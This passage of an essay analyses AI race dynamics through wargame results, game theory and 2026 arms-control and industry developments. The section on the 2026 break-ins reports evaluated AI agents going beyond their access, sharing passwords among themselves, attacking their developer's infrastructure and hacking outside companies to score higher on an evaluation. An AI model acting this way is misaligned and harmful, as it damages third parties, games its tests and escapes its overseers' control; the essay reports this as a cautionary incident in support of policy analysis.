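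Armed force usually played little part before the endgame, except around Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded the island, largely to take control of its chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and they left the two sides more hostile.

The facilitators report that military conflict never improved an endgame. This matters because someone worried about unsafe AI might hope that a limited war would at least buy time. Conflict destroyed data centres, reduced the number of researchers and led to the loss of safety research. It also gave the survivors a strong incentive to deploy whatever AI they had before the enemy did. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

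### Cyber power and visible forces

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that large gaps in either cyber power or military power made a bad ending more likely. But they noticed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and they suggest two reasons. Other teams can see armies and fleets grow, whereas a team could often build up its cyber power secretly. Players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one.

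The first reason fits Jervis's account well. A rival can count ships and decide how many it needs in response, but it can only guess at hidden cyberweapons. The second reason is less certain outside the game because it depends on what the players considered acceptable, and most of them were not soldiers or diplomats.

Attacks that are hard to attribute are a further concern, because threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. Karl Mueller makes this point in the Perry World House collection, and adds that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less.

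Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. The side with the better AI could lose its advantage to one successful theft or act of sabotage, even if its government and companies had pooled their defences. When this happened on the last turn, the facilitators saw anything from sudden negotiations to rapid escalation.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same Perry World House collection, suggests that cyber power could sometimes discourage war. If both sides can get into each other's military systems, neither can be confident that its own complicated plans will work, so starting a war is riskier. He expects this only if their abilities are roughly equal. A state that could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's communications would have much more reason to attack, at least in the short run. Gaps in power were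 also the problem in the games, so a limit that narrows a gap may be more useful than one that lowers total power.

### The runner-up's attack

In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side winning it. By then the players had usually formed two blocs, each made up of a government and its companies.

A typical case begins when China and Tencent learn, from published research or espionage, that Alphabet is close to transformative AI. They expect the system to give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. No treaty protects other states after deployment, so China and Tencent see the system as a threat to their survival as independent powers. They know they may be unable to stop it once it is running, so they act first, either with military force or with a cyber operation that halts the project or puts them in a position to steal it. The American side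 may have intended no harm, but the attack gives it a reason to retaliate or deploy early. The same can happen with the roles reversed.

Making an AI system safe does not remove the trailing state's motive to start a conflict, because a safe system does what its owner wants, and that is what the trailing state fears. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts come to nothing in the endgame because the trailing state started a conflict to avoid living permanently under its adversary's values.

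Suppose the trailing state values a continued race at 60, life under its rival's system at 10, and either a major war or an AI disaster at 0. A strike has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the rival and restoring the race, and otherwise leads to a major war, so it is worth 24. If the rival's system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, waiting is worth 8. Making the system certain to be safe raises the value of waiting from 8 to 10, which is still 14 less than the value of striking.

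Neglecting safety can also provoke an attack. The facilitators saw this most often when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were cutting corners on safety, and China thought their systems were too dangerous to allow. Safety work can remove this motive, but the fear of domination remains.

Real states may be less desperate than the players. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost. In the Perry World House papers, Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies build AGI first, and then copy and apply their work.

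Fearon's argument there is stronger. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks even AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or to provide a near-perfect defence against them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race will still be very hard to conquer, so it has much less reason to risk a war to avoid losing the race. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team can win outright by getting far enough ahead in a single kind of power, which encourages players to see a lead as decisive.

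But Mueller stresses that leaders might attack because they expect AGI to be decisive, whether or not it would be. He advises the state in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, and doubts that governments can do much about companies that exaggerate to attract investors. Policymakers in Washington are also debating preventive action, and CNAS wants them to rehearse when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project.

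### A promise to whoever loses

To ease the runner-up's fear, the facilitators came to favour an advance agreement that every state keeps its autonomy and values. Gruetzemacher and colleagues live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Still, after years of running the game, they had become more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under such an agreement, because they thought it far better than a catastrophe.

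Jervis describes a similar remedy for a different kind of rush. A proposal in the 1970s would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He argued that this would encourage them to stay, because they could wait and see what others did. Without the guarantee, anyone who expected a mass departure had to leave early, before prices collapsed. A guarantee of autonomy would ease the pressure on a state that was losing the AI race in the same way, by making it less harmful to come second. Jervis calls loss of sovereignty the "ultimate cost" of being exploited, and thinks it matters more when the two sides have very different ideologies.

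Suppose that, in the earlier example, the guarantee would raise the value of life under the rival's system from 10 to 50 if the winner honoured it. If the system is certain to be safe, the trailing state should wait when it thinks the guarantee is more than 35 per cent likely to hold. If the system is only 80 per cent likely to be safe, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. Safety research and a guarantee therefore make each other more effective, even though safety alone made little difference.

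A country that develops transformative AI first may no longer have any reason to keep the promises it made to its rivals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China promises to let Western states develop their own transformative AI, perhaps with some restrictions, and then reaches it first. They think the parties would need to build technical safeguards into the system itself to prevent China from breaking the promise. Outsiders would then have to check that the safeguards were there, which would require unprecedented access to a country's most sensitive security project.

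Mueller notes that rewards and reassurances work best when the benefits continue only as long as each side behaves well. Such an arrangement would not restrain the winner of an AGI race if it no longer needed anything from the others. However, the winner would still have reason to fear the losers if they kept a working nuclear deterrent. The winner's promise is therefore easiest to believe if AGI is less decisive than the racers expect, but that is also when the losers need the promise least.

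The parties would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If Western states could use advanced AI only through Chinese systems, they might have to accept the censorship and surveillance built into those systems. The facilitators point out that some governments do not accept their neighbours' current borders or independence, and mention Russia, Taiwan and the two Koreas. Such disputes make it difficult to agree to leave every state alone.

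### Two attempts at real restraint

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force and doesn't provide for inspections. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country can still use AI to detect incoming missiles, suggest targets or advise the person who decides. A leader who has a few minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have little real control.

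The United States had already adopted human control as its own policy in 2022, so it gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the statement. This kind of restraint is comparatively easy because a state has good reason to keep its nuclear weapons under human control even if its rival does not. But the statement does not prevent a future leader from deciding otherwise. Biden left office two months later, and as Jervis observed, leaders cannot bind their successors. The two governments have at least kept talking about AI. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

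Autonomous weapons have been harder to limit because several governments want to use them. In November 2026, after a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on such weapons by 2028, as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

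The decision commits governments to work on a text, but it does not require them to stop developing, selling or using any weapon, and they have not agreed that the eventual rules will be binding. The talks take place under a convention that works by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement, according to ABC News. The talks also leave out cyberweapons, which the facilitators found especially destabilising.

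The United States explained its objections in a 2018 paper for the same series of talks, arguing that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that automation could reduce civilian casualties, for example by helping forces identify targets more accurately. On this view, governments should learn what the technology can do before they restrict it, since an early ban could prevent improvements that save lives. Russia has also argued that existing law is sufficient.

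These are serious arguments about how armies behave once a war has begun, but they do less to address the concern that such weapons make war more likely. A weapon that finds its targets more accurately may kill fewer bystanders, but it may also make a surprise attack more tempting.

### Why only "some" restriction

Avin and colleagues wrote that "(some) restriction" on destabilising uses was beneficial, but did not specify which restrictions. There are good reasons not to restrict everything.

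Some military uses of AI make a state safer without threatening anyone. Mueller's examples include protecting AI systems against attack, spreading them across several sites and getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack. A state that can survive a first strike has less need to strike first, so a ban on all military AI would also rule out some uses that make war less likely.

The line between defence and attack is not always clear, though. Fearon notes that drones helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances and helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Even a purely defensive system can alarm a rival if it could cancel out the rival's deterrent. Fearon thinks concern about American missile defences contributed to Russia's development of new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a long-range, nuclear-powered underwater drone.

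Other limits mainly help whoever is ahead. In the games, one bloc often led in AI research and the other in cyber power. In that situation, a ban on cyberweapons alone would take away the best means the bloc behind in AI has of stopping its rival. That bloc would have good reason to refuse, and might feel even less secure if it accepted. The bloc leading in AI would probably have to offer something in return, such as slower development or a guarantee of autonomy.

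A limit that nobody can check may do more harm than good, because a dishonest state can keep a weapon that honest states give up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems look much the same, so inspectors would need to examine them closely and could learn commercial and military secrets in the process. A nuclear power plant is easier to inspect because the inspection reveals little about a country's armed forces. AI may also make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. For example, an uncrewed warship needs no living quarters, so from the outside it could pass for an autonomous cargo ship.

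Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for instance by running it on different hardware. Something similar happened with rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space launchers stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, which made later limits easier to check.

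By these standards, the use that most needs limiting is probably a secret cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system. It would be hard to see coming, it would give an advantage to whoever acted first, and fear of it could lead a state to launch its weapons early in a crisis. A limit on it would also be among the hardest to verify, since a government could prepare such an attack without building anything a satellite could photograph. But states can reduce the risk without an agreement. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks, which would make an attack less likely to succeed without posing a new threat to rivals.

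## How an early start and goodwill make agreements easier

Avin and colleagues did not explain why an early start or goodwill among players should make agreements easier. Game theory offers a reason for each, and suggests when they will not be enough.

### Why the future matters

Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma may have a reason to cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for years, because a side that defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

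This example uses the earlier payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for defecting alone, and assumes that one defection ends cooperation for good. The weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one is *w*, which is low if the player is impatient or thinks there may not be a next round.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good if

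*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. The two are equal at 0.5, so even a perfectly patient player needs at least an even chance of another round. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating, however much it cares about the future.

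The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this argument famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which uses the same payoffs. A year later, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, he and Robert Keohane applied it to relations between states. They argued that the future influences governments more when they plan far ahead, get quick, reliable news of what others have done, and face much the same stakes from one round to the next.

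The stakes in an AI race grow over time, because most of the prize comes at the end. If the payoff for defecting alone goes from 5 to 20 as transformative AI gets close, the weight players must put on the future to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or 0.89. The weight they actually put on it probably falls, since whoever wins may never need the others again. Both changes make an agreement easier to keep early in the race than late.

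### The last round

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so if both sides know which round is last, both should defect in it. They then have no cooperation left to lose in the second-to-last round, so they should defect in that one too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. In theory, two sides that know they will play exactly six rounds never cooperate, and each ends up with 6 points instead of 18.

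Axelrod faced this problem when he ran two tournaments between computer programs that played the repeated dilemma. Entrants in the first knew that each game would last 200 moves. In the second, he gave every move a small chance of being the last, so that nobody could plan to betray on the last move.

Players of Intelligence Rising may not know exactly when their game will end, but they can see transformative AI approaching on the technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw the two states open negotiations at that point, particularly when players portrayed their leaders realistically. Under time pressure, the states usually failed to agree on terms that satisfied both. Even when they hurriedly drafted an agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in a cyber or military conflict.

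However, the last-round argument implies that players should not cooperate at any stage, yet some did. One likely reason is that real players are unsure about each other. A player may cooperate for most of the game in case its rival is the kind that cooperates in return.

The last round may also be a stag hunt, because an unsafe system could ruin everyone. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium even in that round, so both sides still have something to lose in the round before it. Suppose the last round is worth 3 to each side if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player that defects in the second-last round gains 2 immediately, but loses 2 in the last round if its rival responds by defecting. That loss is just enough to deter a patient player. If the stakes in the last round were five times as high, the player would lose 10 instead of 2.

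High stakes at the end can therefore undermine earlier agreements if the prize goes to a single winner, or support them if everyone would share in a disaster.

### What players can do with more time

Early in a race, nobody knows who will win. Suppose victory is worth 100 and two rivals are considering an agreement to share it equally. A player with an even chance of winning expects 50 either way, so it loses nothing by sharing. Once its chance has risen to 80 per cent, it expects 80 from racing and would give up 30 by sharing. A leader may still accept because it fears a disaster or an attack, but its rival has to offer more.

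Trust and inspections also take time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chances of a good outcome came when players recognised early how large the challenge was, built trust over years, and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. A team that spends one policy action per round, first on a joint institute, then on inspections, and then on a treaty, needs three rounds, or six years of game time. If it starts in the last round, it has time only for the treaty.

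Safety research has the same problem, and the facilitators concluded that players could not leave coordination on it until the last moment. Suppose a safe system requires three safety results, which must be achieved in order, and a team can attempt one per round. With three units of talent, each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success. A team that starts three rounds before the end has a 35 per cent chance of finishing in time. Starting one round earlier raises this to 66 per cent, and two rounds earlier to 84 per cent.

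Players often failed to use the early rounds this way. In the first couple of turns they tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games played before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They usually turned to catastrophic risks later. Most also seemed unaware that their early policies would limit what they could do when transformative AI arrived. Players may therefore see the least need for an agreement when it is easiest to reach.

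A strong start can make players complacent. In some games, players took firm action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals. The facilitators worry that real governments could do the same, letting safety budgets and attention shrink until an accident restores them. By then, an agreement that suited earlier AI systems may not cover newer ones.

It is hard to tell how much the timing itself mattered. Players who cooperated early may have been more cooperative to begin with, and those still negotiating on the last turn may never have been able to agree. To separate the effect of timing from these differences, the facilitators would have had to randomly assign similar groups to negotiate early or late, which they did not do.

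### Three kinds of goodwill

A player who seems well disposed might care what happens to its rivals, trust them to cooperate in return, or just talk a lot about safety. These do not always occur together, and they affect agreements in different ways.

Caring about a rival changes the payoffs. In the stag hunt from the first section, a purely selfish player will cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the player values each point its rival gets at a quarter of a point of its own, 30 per cent is enough. The prisoner's dilemma takes much more goodwill, because a player would have to value its rival's points at two-thirds of its own before it preferred to cooperate with a rival that cooperates. A little goodwill therefore helps most when the players already have a shared disaster to avoid.

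Trust changes what a player expects its rival to do, and it doesn't require affection. A government may dislike its rival and still trust it to avoid a disaster that would hurt both. A government may also care a great deal about the rest of the world and race anyway, because it expects its rival to race.

Talk is the easiest of the three to observe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in almost every game at least one team became a champion of AI safety, sometimes only midway through. They think these champions were often crucial in steering the game towards safer deployment, but even a strong champion did not ensure a good ending. The facilitators also acknowledge that some champions may have been expressing the player's own views or cynically seeking soft power.

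Technology companies spent a lot of time persuading their own government and the rival one that safety mattered. Many then gave safety a low priority in their own research. In one of the facilitators' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty that forbids it to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, but keeps advancing them in secret.

The facilitators considered both governments somewhat more responsible than the companies, especially in the endgame. Players in the Chinese government's role tended to put safe AI first, and the facilitators judged them at least as diligent as the American team. This is weak evidence about the real China, since most players were European or American and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles.

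Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. These games may not show whether concern about AI risk is enough to make cooperation easy, because the rules asked players to pursue the goals of their roles. A worried student may have acted ruthlessly because they were playing a ruthless chief executive.

### A rival who may never stop

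In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how much trust two firms need before they will stop a dangerous race. They wrote it before their paper on pacing, and its model gives firms fewer options. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again.

Profits and disasters work much as they do in the pacing model, but there is no safety threshold that can catch up. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

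If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race has a definite limit. A firm whose rival has stopped weighs the extra profit from continuing against the risk of losing everything, and beyond a certain point it prefers to stop too. Either firm can therefore stop at that point, confident that the other will follow.

Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. News that a firm has stopped reaches its rival only after a random delay, and each firm thinks the other might be a "crazy type", the paper's term for a firm that never stops, whatever it sees. A sane government might behave the same way if it thought defeat was as bad as extinction.

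If the unit of time is a year, a firm's progress in the main example raises its own profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 per cent. Firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so a race has a 63 per cent chance of causing a disaster within its first year.

Slow news matters little if each firm is certain that the other is rational. As long as the average delay is under 15 years, there is no equilibrium in which they race for ever, although disaster may strike before they stop. Doubt changes this completely. With an average delay of 40 months, the formulas in the paper give three zones of trust:

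- **Low trust.** If each firm thinks the other is less than 7 per cent likely to be rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust.** Between 7 and 26 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop. Neither is willing to stop first, so they have to stop together.
- **High trust.** Above 26 per cent, a firm may be willing to stop first. Two rational firms could still race for ever, but the chance of this is at most 12 per cent if each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not. At 80 per cent trust, it is below 1 per cent.

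These thresholds are low because the race is so dangerous that a firm has little to lose by trusting its rival. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, they would rise from 7 and 26 per cent to 37 and 54 per cent. The figures therefore suggest that firms need more trust when the danger is smaller, but they are no guide to how much real companies need.

### When faster news makes things worse

Fudenberg and Koh found that rivals do not always find it easier to stop when they can check on each other more quickly. In the table, each firm thinks the other is about 8 per cent likely to be rational. The values, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, are multiples of a firm's current annual profits.

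| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | 40 months | 12 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for ever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop on a date when a rational rival also stops | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race past that date until there is proof that the rival has stopped | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first and hope that the rival follows | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| What rational firms can do in equilibrium | Stop together, or race for ever | Only race for ever | One stops first and the other follows |

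With a delay of 40 months, a firm that waited for proof would probably spend years in a dangerous race after its rival had stopped, so it does better to stop on the date and hope that the rival does too.

With a delay of 12 months, each firm loses less by waiting and prefers to wait. But if both wait, neither ever sees the proof it is waiting for. Stopping first is still worth less to each firm than racing, so both race until disaster.

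When the average delay is six months, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. In this example, firms can no longer stop together once the average delay falls below about 28 months. Stopping becomes possible again, with one firm going first, below about seven months.

The recovery is fragile. At six months, two rational firms could still have up to a 90 per cent chance of racing for ever, and if trust is below about 5 per cent, even instant news cannot help.

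The setback also affects only a narrow range of trust, from about 7 to 12 per cent in this example. Above that range, one firm becomes willing to stop first before the temptation to wait is strong enough to ruin a joint stop. Rivals with very little trust may therefore need much faster inspections, since a modest improvement could leave them worse off, but this does not show that inspections are generally harmful.

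Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as support for the motto "trust, but verify" in *Import AI 468* and compared it with nuclear arms control. He thinks AI companies will need ways to share information about their progress and to check that it is true. This view fits most of the results, as long as the checking is fast enough.

The assumption that stopping is permanent matters because a real company that halts its research can usually resume. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat of resuming could either prolong a race or help rivals stop sooner. They also consider a danger that remains after both firms stop. A high but steady risk of this kind does not help end the race, because stopping would not remove it. Only a risk that grows with further progress gives firms a reason to stop, and firms that already face a severe risk have less left to protect.

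### The exchange at Davos

In January 2026, Dario Amodei shared a stage with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. According to the forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

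The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down. He answered that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both sides to slow down. But he said that if the United States stopped selling those adversaries advanced chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

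Amodei had the same concern about the technology in both cases, but his trust in the rival differed, and that decided whether he thought a slowdown was possible.

On another panel, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he said, as quoted in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. If both men meant what they said, their situation was closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma the newsletter described, since each would slow down if everyone else did.

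But the offer alone is weak evidence, because a company that secretly planned to race would also gain if its rivals slowed down, and so would have good reason to make the same offer. A promise is more convincing if keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic had once made such a promise, pledging to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

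In February 2026, a month after Davos, the company dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and to improve transparency and accountability. A company that cared about safety but did not trust its rivals might well have done this, but so might one that had come to find the pledge inconvenient, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it was.

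The offers became more public over the year. In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if serious risks were found. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Amodei kept his condition, writing on 6 December that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", but added "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also wanted the pause to be verifiable, as Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

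A simultaneous freeze spares each side from having to go first. But each side would still have to stop on the agreed day without waiting for proof that the other had done so. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the faster that proof arrives, the more trust it takes to stop without waiting for it.

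## How a shared threat brings rivals together and excuses hostile acts

Rivals who start late and distrust each other may still reach an agreement if something frightens them both. In the games Avin and colleagues watched, this could be an unsafe or destabilising technology nearing completion, or a major accident.

An accident gives every player the same evidence at the same moment. Suppose a government believes that a serious accident is 50 per cent likely in any year if current AI systems are dangerous, and 5 per cent likely if they are not. If it starts with a 20 per cent estimate that the systems are dangerous, one accident within a year should raise that estimate to 71 per cent. Its rival has reason to change its mind too, and each knows that the other saw the accident.

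A technology nearing completion is less persuasive as a shared threat than an accident, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Its developer knows the most about it and has a motive to play down the danger, while a rival who raises the alarm may only want time to catch up. The warning also tends to come late, when the developer is close to success and little time remains to negotiate. An accident can happen earlier, but it will bring rivals together only if it is serious enough to alarm them and they are still able to act afterward.

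Two sides can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Linda Babcock and others in which people interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on the role they were playing. After an accident at an American company, a Chinese team might conclude that AI is dangerous, or only that Americans are careless. Unless it thinks its own company could have the same accident, it may see a reason to attack the American project rather than to cooperate.

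### What changes when both sides are afraid

Fear makes racing look less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side and defecting alone is worth 5. If any race might also end in a disaster worth −10 to both, the choice depends on how likely they think that is. If both put the chance at 5 per cent, defecting alone is still worth 4.25, so each prefers to defect. At 20 per cent it is worth only 2, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does better to cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. This change depends only on the players' estimate of the danger, so it can happen even if the danger itself stays the same.

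A threat also draws governments' attention, which is scarce in Intelligence Rising because each government has only two policy actions per round. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe government policy in their games as more reactive than proactive, and they say unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

Finally, a threat can make it politically easier to deal with a rival. Concessions that may look naive in quiet times can look responsible after an accident. Making them is easier still once someone else has gone first. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. But about an hour after Dario Amodei published his case for one in September 2026, Musk wrote that "Dario is right."

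### The boys at Robbers Cave

The best-known experiment on hostile groups with a common goal took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues chose 22 boys of about 11, all from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families, and split them into two groups. For about a week the groups lived apart, and each formed its own habits and took a name, the Rattlers or the Eagles.

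The researchers then brought the groups together for a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys traded insults, raided each other's cabins and burned a flag. Shared meals and films did not help, and some meals turned into food fights.

In the last stage, the researchers arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. They cut off the camp's water supply, and both groups searched for the fault. The boys pooled their money to hire a film. When a truck meant to fetch food would not start, the two groups together pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. Hostility returned after the earliest tasks but faded over the series.

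At the end of the tournament stage, about 7 per cent of the friends each group named came from the other group. By the end of the camp, the share had risen to 36 per cent among the Rattlers and 23 per cent among the Eagles. The Rattlers spent five dollars of prize money on drinks for everyone. The boys had apparently excused the raids, much as players in Intelligence Rising sometimes excused espionage.

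The experiment has serious weaknesses. It had only two groups and no comparison camp where the tournament ended without shared problems, so some of the improvement may have come from the end of the competition. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the adults were really a third group, with power over the other two. Gina Perry described in *The Lost Boys* (2018) an earlier experiment that Sherif abandoned, held at Middle Grove in New York State in 1953. The boys had made friends before the researchers divided them. When the staff secretly damaged property to start a fight, the boys came to suspect the staff instead of each other.

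Middle Grove may encourage anyone who hopes that early friendships can survive competition. But nobody at Robbers Cave could gain from leaving the truck where it was, and everyone could see who was pulling. In an AI race, an unsafe system is often one competitor's own project, which that competitor may still hope to win with. Both camps were also small, but this difference from an AI race matters more.

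A danger from outside the rivalry is closer to the broken water supply. A biological weapon that terrorists made with AI would threaten both the American and Chinese governments and benefit neither. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses like this is the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He expects it to be harder to agree on joint testing of models before release, and harder still to agree on a limit to how fast AI can improve itself.

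### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI industry had an accident of roughly the kind that Avin and colleagues had described. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Clark, an agent discovered that it could write files into a software store on OpenAI's network. Agents began leaving each other messages there to share passwords and techniques, and went on to attack OpenAI's infrastructure.

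On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents had also reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they did so to score higher on the evaluation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

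Several joint statements followed within four months.

| Date | Statement | Main reasons its backers gave | What they asked for or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier*, by employees of AI companies | AI may soon automate AI research, and nobody wants to slow down alone | American support for an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay, which rival company heads endorsed | AI is speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinated limits on speed |
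| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | The industry can govern itself | Voluntary controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| 9 November | Paris Call, by nine governments and nine companies | AI crosses borders, and safety is needed for wide adoption | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and warnings about incidents |

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure but does not mention the break-ins. Its signatories instead cited the risk that automated research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it, and they wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, a prominent AI researcher, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In a stag hunt, this can be valuable even if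 nobody learns anything new about the danger, because each side finds out that the others are worried too.

The statement began with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It asked only for the ability to slow AI down. OpenAI supported it in similarly cautious terms and said it thought the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

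The break-ins more clearly influenced what came next. On 3 September, sponsors of AI safety laws in several American states called such agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Nine days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. His reasons match the two triggers in the 2020 paper: a dangerous technology getting close and a recent accident.

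Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News.

The White House accord is harder to attribute to the break-ins. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, but President Trump presented it as proof that the industry could police itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding" and Amodei called "a start". It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it did not commit anyone to slow down. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent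 and independent.

The Paris Call deals more directly with the kind of accident that had happened. In its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, even during training and internal use. All signatories also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. But developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the document was too weak.

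### How much the accident explains

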